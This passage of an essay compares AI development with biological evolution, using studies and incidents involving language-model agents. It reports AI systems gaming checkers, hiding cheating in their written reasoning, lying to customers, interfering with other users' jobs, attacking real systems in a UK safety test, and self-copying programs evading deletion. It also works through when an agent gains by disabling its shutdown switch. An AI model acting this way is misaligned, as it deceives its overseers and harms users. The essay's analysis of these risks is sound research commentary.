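| What counts as death | Running out of energy, or leaving no copies | Withdrawal from service, though the company can keep the weights and bring the model back |
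| Who controls reproduction | The experimenter's program or, in some worlds, the robots through their own behaviour | The company, or anyone who downloads the weights if they are public |

A popular model runs on more servers than an unpopular one, but its copies are identical, so they have no differences for natural selection to act on. Closing a conversation is also not a death in the evolutionary sense, because the model's weights remain unchanged.

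In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich treat the differences between AI development and biological evolution as matters of degree. They adopt fellow philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a population can be more or less Darwinian. An animal inherits its genes from one or two parents and usually differs from them only slightly. AI developers can give a model many "parents" by borrowing ideas from competitors, and they sometimes replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to foresight. Mutation has no aim, but engineers choose changes they expect to work and keep the models that do what they want.

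### Training, choosing and selling

Arguments about AI evolution often merge three processes: training a model, choosing among models and selling them.

Gradient training, like natural selection, can produce abilities that nobody designed, but it is not natural selection because nothing reproduces or dies. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that have to survive.

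Developers may also train several versions of a model, discard most of them and build the next model from the best one. This is selection with inheritance, much like breeding horses. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, which automates much of this work. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it and tests the result on two sets of programming problems. Agents that do well are more likely to become parents. The agents can get better at improving agents, but people chose the tests that determine which ones reproduce.

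Finally, customers choose among products. Companies withdraw the models that nobody uses, and rivals imitate the ones that sell.

Training, developers' choices and users' choices can favour different traits. A training run might reward short answers, the developers might then keep the version that makes the fewest mistakes, and users might prefer the app that flatters them. These processes also work at very different speeds. The Khepera experiment selected among 100 robots in each of 100 generations, whereas a company may choose among a handful of candidate models a few times a year. With so few choices, selection is unlikely to build a complicated trait from nothing, but it can spread one that training has already produced. Prompts and agent software are much easier to change than models, so selection could act on them much faster.

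### The case that competition favours selfish AI

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition among AI developers meets the conditions for natural selection and will favour selfish systems. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions, which closely resemble Dennett's. AI systems vary in their goals and abilities. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers adapt or imitate what already exists. People adopt and copy some systems more than others.

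Selection then favours whatever makes a system spread, which includes being useful, merely seeming useful, and being hard to switch off. An AI system that a company has built into its daily operations will probably last longer than one it can turn off without trouble. Hendrycks also expects systems with weak rules to do better, because an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it.

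He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. He doubts that the usual reasons for helpfulness in nature would protect people. AI systems have no reason to help humans under Hamilton's rule, since the two share no inherited information. Exchanging favours works only while both sides have something to offer, and people may have little to offer a far more capable system.

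Although people decide which AI systems to build, Hendrycks argues that competition limits their choice, leaving little practical difference between artificial and natural selection. If one firm saves money by handing decisions to AI, its rivals must do the same or lose business, whatever their managers would prefer.

The weakest step in the argument is from selection to selfishness. Hendrycks's list of things that meet Lewontin's conditions includes car designs and musical genres. He points out that these are not agents and so do not pose the same danger. But they show that we can predict very little from the conditions alone. The traits that evolve depend on which ones lead people to copy a system.

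### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich dispute the argument that selection will make AI systems selfish. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, for which the usual test is whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. Dog breeders have produced meek and obedient breeds by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from mating. The dogs varied, passed on their traits and reproduced unequally, so they met Lewontin's conditions, but the result was the opposite of selfishness. Developers likewise try to weed out AI systems that deceive or seek power, which puts those systems at a disadvantage.

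Domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. In both cases, however, the danger comes from what the people doing the selection want.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition has to erode safety. Airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights, and flying has become much safer. Nuclear power has also become much safer, under strict regulation. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and its makers don't fully understand how it works. But they answer that farmers improved crops for thousands of years without understanding genes, although breeding sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

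The airline comparison depends on passengers hearing about crashes. A firm may not notice that its AI system is making it increasingly hard to switch suppliers, and customers cannot select against a trait they do not see. Safety regulators could check for such a trait, but they would first have to know what to look for.

Boudry and Friederich say their reply would no longer hold if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Blind selection could then produce the selfishness that Hendrycks fears. They don't think every loss of human control would lead to this kind of selection. A highly intelligent system might plan its own successors instead of leaving them to chance. That process would not be Darwinian, though it could still be catastrophic for people.

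### A market that selected for wrong answers

Breeders can also change a trait without meaning to. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with language-model agents that could go bankrupt. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and its only tool was for submitting the answer.

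An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market it then lost 500 for a wrong answer, and in another it lost 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed the agent and chose a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors. The same language model then rewrote the parent's prompt for a new agent, with instructions to vary it but no information about the market. The agents did not receive the rules or any feedback either, and they had no memory.

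Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also did ten runs of a neutral version in which the program removed two agents per round and chose parents entirely at random.

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

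Charging for tokens made accuracy collapse, even though the rules didn't penalize correct answers and the prompt-writer wasn't biased against them. The model needs to write out its working to multiply large numbers. Across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82. Prompts that spread in the token market included "You are a silent calculator", while those that spread in the other market told agents to double-check their work.

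Accuracy also rose in the neutral runs, though not significantly, so rewriting may by itself tend to make prompts more careful. Selection in the token market therefore worked against any such tendency, and selection in the other market probably explains only part of the rise in accuracy there.

The accounts work like a robot's energy budget. In the token market, an agent with average costs at first lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. By the end it lost 60 per round and would have gone bankrupt in its seventeenth. The average agent therefore never supported itself, and the population depended on the 1,000 new units created for each newcomer, like the free newborns in early versions of PolyWorld. In the other market, an agent broke even at 80% accuracy and gained 70 units per round at 94%.

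The experiment differs from natural selection in important ways. Pilgrim and colleagues' program ranked agents by profit to choose parents, and the agents had no control over their reproduction. The team emphasises that it specified no fitness function, but acknowledges that the design resembles an evolutionary algorithm with an economic score. It also chose a task in which it already knew that length and accuracy go together. The results are good evidence that selecting for one trait can change another that nobody priced, which weakens the assurance that AI systems will have only the traits people select for. The experiment provides no evidence that markets produce AI systems that seek power or resist being switched off.

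The underlying model can matter as much as the rules. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which agents could donate to one another, and the more successful half of each generation advised the next. Over ten generations, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, while agents built on GPT-4o became less cooperative.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal *PNAS* that AI systems able to evolve may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry accepts the distinction, which matches his own, but disagrees with them about how close AI is to the ecosystem scenario.

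One dispute is whether selecting AI for intelligence makes it harder to control. Breeders have selected animals for traits that do not help them escape, such as fur colour. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that AI is different because developers select for cognitive ability, which makes a system better at deceiving people and escaping control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so improving at chess gives it no new way to affect the people running it. An agent that writes software and has internet access can use its skills more widely. Boudry's stronger argument is that ability does not create a motive to escape.

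Another dispute is about who does the selecting. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can copy and alter them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider this situation closer to ecology than to farming. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement, and a criminal for the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders shaped dogs too, in many directions. If people breed an addictive AI system for profit, he blames them, as he would blame cigarette makers.

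The dispute is partly about words. Hendrycks would call an addictive system selfish if it spread at its users' expense, while Boudry thinks the word misleads when people are doing the selecting. Users are worse off either way, but whether people do the selecting matters for the remedy, because a law can change what a company selects for but not the incentives of a program that copies itself.

They also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that a deceptive model is unlikely to last, because developers retrain it and select against deception in later releases. But Ofria's digital organisms got past his filter by copying themselves slowly only during the test, which suggests that such selection can fail. Retraining, too, works directly only against deception that developers detect. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, but Ofria's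 organisms misled him without any motives.

The comparison is also limited, because Ofria's organisms spread by replicating quickly outside the test, whereas a language model that passes its tests and then behaves differently will spread only if that behaviour leads people to use or copy it more. Flattery might do that, but sabotage probably would not.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers have to judge complex systems mainly by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. For example, if a failure occurs once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it. They conclude that regulators should act before the danger is certain. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that such precaution ignores what people lose by going without a technology, citing opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

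### A reason to survive that needs no evolution

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, argued in 2019 that there is no reason to expect AI to have a survival drive. As Boudry and Friederich summarise the argument, humans seek dominance because natural selection shaped them, and intelligence does not bring such drives with it. On this view, someone who expects a machine to want power is attributing an animal's motives to it.

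The best-known reply is instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and it does not depend on evolution. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, puts it this way: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The system only has to predict that it will not finish its task if someone switches it off, even if it does not value survival for its own sake.

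Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Doing nothing about the switch earns it 8 points on average. If it can disable the switch at a cost of 1 point, it earns 9, so an agent that maximises points will disable it. More generally, it gains by interfering whenever

chance of shutdown × value of finishing > cost of interfering

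The calculation doesn't depend on the task, so the argument applies to many goals. But it assumes that the agent compares long-term outcomes, knows about the switch and can disable it. The result also depends on the other terms in the agent's goal. If the designer subtracts a further 5 points for touching the switch, disabling it earns only 4, and the agent leaves it alone. Omohundro allowed for this when he predicted that AI systems would have a drive toward self-preservation "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise".

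Critics say this reply also models AI too closely on living things. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observes that researchers usually imagine an advanced AI as a rational agent pursuing a goal, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He has also described AI products as loose collections of models that run for a brief task and then stop, with no lasting entity that could have an interest in surviving. Boudry argues that the word "goal" hides the difference between a program's narrow, temporary goals and an animal's, which stay with it in every situation and include staying alive.

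The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that it is justified to describe AI systems in terms of goals and motives because this helps predict what they do. That is a reasonable test, and such a description can help predict a system's behavior on one task but not on another.

The criticism limits where the argument from instrumental convergence applies, but does not refute it. If a model answers one question and stops, running longer would not help it complete its task. An agent that plans over a week-long project can have a reason to avoid shutdown during that week, even if its goal is narrow and ends with the project. The strength of that reason depends on how the agent was built and trained, so we cannot determine it from the argument alone.

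LeCun and Zador are therefore right that AI has not inherited a survival drive the way animals have, but that does not mean AI will never act to preserve itself. Another possible source of such behavior is the text language models learn from, because the people who wrote it did evolve. Boudry attributes models' deceptive or threatening text to imitation of human writing, with no selfish goal behind it. That distinction may be reassuring for a chatbot, but it matters less for an agent that can act on what it writes, because an imitated attempt to avoid shutdown could have the same effect as a sincere one.

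### Evolution as an analogy for training

Some writers compare evolution to training. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people want food, comfort and friendship, and many use contraception. Similarly, a training process that increases one score might produce a system that pursues something else.

The analogy supports the possibility that a system optimised for one result will aim at something else, because other aims may have led to the same behaviour during optimisation. The simulated prey that inherited a reward for eating poison are an artificial example of how far a reward can drift from reproductive success. For examples closer to language models, Pilgrim and colleagues cite studies in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave much more broadly, and in which training for human approval produced flattery at the expense of accuracy.

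The analogy is a much weaker basis for predicting how often this will happen or which aims will result, because training differs from evolution in several ways.

Training gives far more detailed feedback than evolution does. A Khepera predator's score was a single total, which didn't indicate which connection strengths to change. When a language model learns to predict text, the training program calculates an error for every word and uses it to work out how to adjust every weight. Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution, because a long task may end in a single reward. Even then, the program can adjust all the weights that made the rewarded actions more likely, without waiting for a helpful random mutation.

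Evolution also acts on behaviour less directly than gradient training does. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, selection could change what agents found rewarding but not what they learned during their lives. Gradient training changes the same network that later performs the task.

Developers can design the training data too. Prey that evolve where every predator is dangerous may be too cautious when the predators become harmless, as in the earlier example of the field and the thicket. A developer who foresees the problem can include harmless predators too from the start. Developers can also examine a trained model to find out why it behaves well, which has no equivalent in evolution, and they can test it in unusual situations and retrain it before release.

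These advantages make it easier to give a system the intended aim, but only if the feedback measures the right thing and the tests cover the situations that matter. If the measure is bad, more detailed feedback will teach the system that measure faster. The analogy with evolution gives developers a reason to check a system's aims separately from its score, and they have better ways to check because engineering differs from evolution.

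### What would bring AI closer to the robots

AI systems would begin to evolve without human selection if several changes came together:

- Agents earn money and pay for their own computing, so that their income decides which of them keep running.
- They start copies of themselves and must fund those copies.
- The copies differ in their prompts, memories or weights, and pass the differences on.
- Nobody approves each copy, and nobody can reliably find and delete them.
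- This continues for many generations.

Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had accounts and heritable variation, but relied on a program to copy them. Other experiments have produced copying without sustained evolution. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 study in which language models exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They write that neither result is a consequence of evolution, but that such abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Copying alone would not be enough, because exact copies have no differences for selection to act on.

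AI agents that store what they learn may produce heritable variation. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. The first uses it once and keeps no record. The second saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score and uses it again, and developers later train a new model on its work. The new model can then inherit the shortcut even if nobody chose it. This is close to Lamarckian inheritance, and it can be much faster than waiting for mutations. A security check before the agent saves a skill could keep the shortcut from being passed on. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) warns that changes to an agent's model, memory or tools can create risks that the original agent didn't have.

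If such agents ever spread by themselves, attempts to remove them would become a selection pressure. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. In an invented example, a rogue program has a million ordinary copies and ten that are harder to detect. Each week, defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies and 90% of the others, and every survivor then becomes 20 copies.

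| Week | Ordinary copies | Harder to detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 80 |
| 5 | 320 | 320 |
| 7 | 13 | 1,280 |

The defence nearly eliminates the ordinary copies, but the harder-to-catch copies double every week. According to the HUN-REN summary, the three researchers conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". The example supports a weaker requirement, because if each survivor could make only five copies a week, both kinds would decline even if the defenders still missed one in ten of the harder-to-catch copies. Imperfect control can work if it keeps every variant declining and the population dies out before a better variant appears. Expensive computing would help, because each copy would need to find more money or steal more machines.

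Boudry finds it reassuring that computer viruses have spread since the 1980s without bringing down civilisation. He expects feral AI to lead to a similar contest between attackers and defenders, with well-behaved AI systems helping the defenders. But in their paper, he and Friederich class most computer viruses as only marginally Darwinian, because they reproduce without mutation or recombination. People write most new strains. Decades of experience with viruses are therefore good evidence of how well defenders can handle self-copying programs, but much weaker evidence of how well they could handle programs that improve through their own inherited variation.

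Boudry nevertheless supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would first need a way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers the agent system around the model as well as the model itself, since a model that cannot change by itself may still be part of a system that copies, alters and selects its own agents.

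## What today's AI systems do in comparable situations

Evolved robots usually begin with random controllers, so a tendency to hunt or flee has to arise by mutation and then spread. A language model has already learned from human writing before it enters a simulated world, and it may attack or share from the first step. Its behaviour could come from selection inside the simulation, its training or the wording of its prompt.

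### Language models that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents gathering food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gains 50 from each food source and dies when its energy runs out. It can use 150 units to reproduce. It can also send messages, give energy to a nearby agent, or kill one and take its energy. The prompt explains these rules and sets no goal.

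In one experiment, agents running GPT-4o mini had plenty of food and could not attack or share. They reproduced without being told to, and the population grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the agents have an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But the prompt offered only six main actions (four directions, "stay" and "reproduce"), so an agent choosing at random would also have reproduced when it had enough energy. The researchers compared the agents' movements with a random walk but report no random baseline for reproduction.

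They then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north, either by a safe route or through poison that the prompt described as deadly. The table shows the share of trials in which agents attacked, shared energy or followed the instruction.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poison |
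|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, so there were probably six trials per condition. With so few trials, even the largest differences are uncertain. If calling the world a game had no effect on GPT-4o, a gap as large as 83% versus 17% would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

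Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts. A single instinct should make a model both more willing to kill for energy and more reluctant to enter poison, but models that showed one tendency did not consistently show the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and always entered the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison, but it gave its energy away and never attacked. The researchers also write that larger models were more aggressive, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

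Another explanation for the poison test is that a model may have stayed out of the poison because a dead agent cannot fetch treasure. Agents that obeyed got only about 7 steps north, compared with 14 on the safe route, probably because the poison killed them on the way. Avoiding death in order to complete the task would be an example of instrumental convergence, which does not require a wish to live.

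### Selection, human text or the prompt

Selection did not produce the attacks, because every agent in a trial ran the same model with the same standing instructions, leaving no heritable differences to select. Killing also could not have led to more offspring in the test without food. The killer would have had at most 40 units, far short of the 150 needed for a child, and the extra 20 would have kept it alive for only about 20 more steps. If PolyWorld or the Harvard worlds had used those rules, a mutation for killing would have given no reproductive advantage.

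Masumori and Ikegami favour the explanation that the attacks come from what the models learned from human text. People often write about threats and scarce resources, and a model that learns to predict this writing may also learn the reasoning in it. One agent told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive", which fits this explanation well. But five of the eight models never attacked, although all eight had learned from human text.

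Later training may explain some of the difference. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from the combination of initial training on text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Reinforcement learning and other stages after fine-tuning contributed less. The team does not extend this finding to other companies' models. Researchers could separate the causes by repeating the starvation test on each model before and after fine-tuning.

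The prompt may also have affected the agents' behavior. It told them they could "attack and kill" others for energy, and it showed each agent its age in "steps survived" and a list of its descendants. Milder wording gave similar results in preliminary tests, but the prompt still offered attacking as an option. Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o attacked less in a "game" because its earlier attacks reflected a real instinct, but it may simply have written what suited each scene. In *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, reinthal found that phrases encouraging long-term thinking and agency had opposite effects on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview depending on the surrounding prompt.

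The attacks therefore resemble those of evolved predators without having the same origin, and the robot simulations did not predict which models would attack.

Language models with explicit goals are more like robots with a written score. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tries to maximise profit. The blog post *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned much more than earlier models, partly by lying and fixing prices. It promised one customer a refund and then debated whether to pay the $3.50, reasoning that "every dollar counts". The robot experiments gave reason to expect this kind of result, because selection for a score often favoured methods that the designer had not intended. Unlike the robots, Opus 4.6 received its score as an instruction, and no population of competing vendors had to evolve first.

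### One agent for everyone, or one each

People increasingly send AI agents to get things that other people's agents also want, such as computing time or a doctor's appointment. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this with up to five models in 77 scenarios where resources were too scarce to meet every request in full. It compared a single agent serving everyone, called a coordinator, with a team in which each person had their own agent.

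The table shows results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could message one another. The first two rows give the value of completed work as a percentage of the maximum possible value. The third row gives the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time, counting only cases where the agents also rebooked the patient who lost a slot.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
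|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

With the computing budget, agents often did nothing. The share of agents that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Teams that could not exchange messages did even worse, reaching 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

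Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. The group usually scored higher in runs with such interference than in other runs of the same scenario. The researchers used another language model to judge whether the owner had consented, and they did not check its judgments against human ones.

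At the clinic, agents often had the information they needed but did not use it. In one version, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients Opus 5's team failed to book in time, at least one agent had learned every relevant fact by the end. Direct messages did not necessarily help. In the runs where teams with and without them could be compared, Opus 5 succeeded 69.5% of the time with direct messages and 81.0% without, though agents without them could still read shared patient notes.

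Paliskara and colleagues greatly improved the clinic teams by changing their instructions. They told agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the rates for the coordinators, which had not received these instructions.

In a fourth set of scenarios, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user made a special request, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it available when ordering only 47% to 67% of the time. The researchers reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The request then succeeded in 73.1% of Opus 5 runs and 62.3% of Sonnet 5 runs,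 compared with 45.5% and 30.3% in reruns without the rule.

Unread messages and a lack of leadership explain these teams' failures better than evolved selfishness does. The results superficially resemble those of the token experiment, in which unrelated robots worked mostly for themselves while clones cooperated. But the agents in each team ran the same model, so by that experiment's logic they should have cooperated as the clones did. They also had no offspring and could not spread copies of themselves by helping, so the robot simulations are of little use in predicting their failures.

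Identical agents can interfere with each other because they are identical. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had the same information and could complete up to eight jobs. Some groups received no number in their prompts, some received one number for the whole group, and in others each agent received a different number.

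| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Gemini | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

The agents' overall preference for one resource hardly changed between the second and third conditions. Sol agents chose it in 160 of 216 requests when groups shared a number, and in 158 when they did not. The improvement therefore came from how the choices were distributed among the groups. The numbers did not help Haiku, because it chose the same resource every time.

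Elfwing and Doya's mating robots also often did better as a mixture, which selection could maintain. The language models were not under selection, so the researchers had to supply the differences. The robot experiment shows why a mixture can be useful, but nobody could have predicted from it that a random number would create one.

### A cheat that spread through a library

A habit can also spread among agents without reproduction. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. The researchers told them not to cheat and warned that they would be caught. In the first hour, the agents solved 37 problems. Then one found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and the method for exploiting it spread through the agents'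 shared library. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents began to "solve" the remaining problems.

Nine agents deliberately used the flaw, and another five resisted at first but gave in after seeing others progress faster. Twenty-four refused, and some of them reported the cheating. The other 62 never noticed the flaw. Of the 38 that did, 14 cheated, a little over a third.

PolyWorld's indolent cannibals and the other examples of specification gaming gave good reason to expect that some agents would exploit a faulty checker. How the cheat spread is less familiar from the robot experiments. Gemini's agents could read about a method and refuse it, whereas the robots in Bredeche and colleagues' experiment picked a genome at random from those they had received and could not judge whether using it was acceptable. A single trick spreading for half an hour is also far from sustained evolution, which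 would need further variations on the trick to appear and compete.

### Training away the visible signs

Competition can also shape behaviour during training. In 2019, OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place. The agents improved through reinforcement learning rather than evolution, but the Khepera experiments had already shown how one side's new strategy can force the other to change.

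Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to check whether a model is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the written reasoning too.

In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. As training continued, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheats that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the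 drop.

That drop counts words rather than cheats, and the number of cheats the model admitted may have fallen much less. Suppose it cheated 100 times in a sample at the start and 126 times in an equal sample at the end, which takes the 26% rise at face value. It would have left about 11 cheats unmentioned at first and 46 later, so the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On these assumptions, the model still admitted most of its cheating but wrote less about it, while unmentioned cheating became about four times as common.

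Ofria's "organisms that played dead" are a useful comparison because in both cases the pressure acted on a visible sign and left another way to get the benefit. The organisms could still copy themselves quickly outside the test, and the model could still cheat without discussing it.

The two cases also differ in important ways. Ofria's organisms had to distinguish the test from normal life, but the Gemini model only had to write differently, which it could do without recognising a test or knowing that anyone was reading. Google's training also adjusted one network directly, while Ofria's experiment relied on a suitable mutant multiplying. Ofria's experiment predicted the kind of failure, but not its size or how quickly it would develop.

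Google now tries to avoid this pressure. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's statement that it does not train directly against its monitors or use their output as a training signal. He also notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, though it is unclear how much this affects its behaviour. In one case, it declined to hijack a compiler because it expected that doing so would make it a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. The model's good behaviour may depend on its belief that researchers are watching, which is closer to the situation that Ofria's filter created but is not evidence that training selected the model for deceiving them.

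Training can also make a model behave worse when it is tested. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, from Astral Codex Ten, describes work by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, including ones that encouraged cheating. This model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on graded tasks. On ordinary requests it was no worse than the normal model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that its work would be graded and making the grader visible.

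Unlike Ofria's organisms, Hacker Opus behaved worse when tested, because its training had rewarded cheating on graded tasks. The evolutionary result helps explain why a system may respond to signs of testing, but whether it then behaves better or worse depends on what training rewards.

Current models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from Gray Swan, a security company that tested models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). Gray Swan says models often learn to cheat in training, when they can get a reward for passing a check without doing the task. The range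 suggests that cheating is far from inevitable, though a low rate is less reassuring if a model can tell it is being tested.

### Attacks during a British safety test

The most serious conduct described here came from models that had never hunted or reproduced. On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving their research systems during a test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had disabled some safety filters to test what the models could do if misused.

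Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 instances involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said it knew of no real-world harm. In October it published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

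The test setup partly explains the agents' behavior. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and said this pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive attempts. The testers also had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access), because they assumed that models with alignment training did not need the instruction.

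The agents had a task and the means to act on the internet, and they kept looking for ways to finish it. The predator and prey simulations do not help explain this behaviour, because attacking did not earn these agents energy or offspring, and they had no ancestors that had survived by attacking. Instrumental convergence fits better, because access to more systems is useful for many tasks, but the incident provides no evidence that either model was trying to preserve itself.

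The nearest parallel in the robot experiments is Gaak's escape at Magna, where staff left a working robot in a pen that could not hold it. AISI likewise gave capable agents a route to the outside world and relied on them not to misuse it. The AISI incident shows that a system without predatory instincts can still attack people while pursuing an assigned task, so the fact that AI did not evolve is less reassuring on its own. The incident is much weaker evidence of how often these models would do so in ordinary use, where tasks usually have solutions and the safety filters are on.
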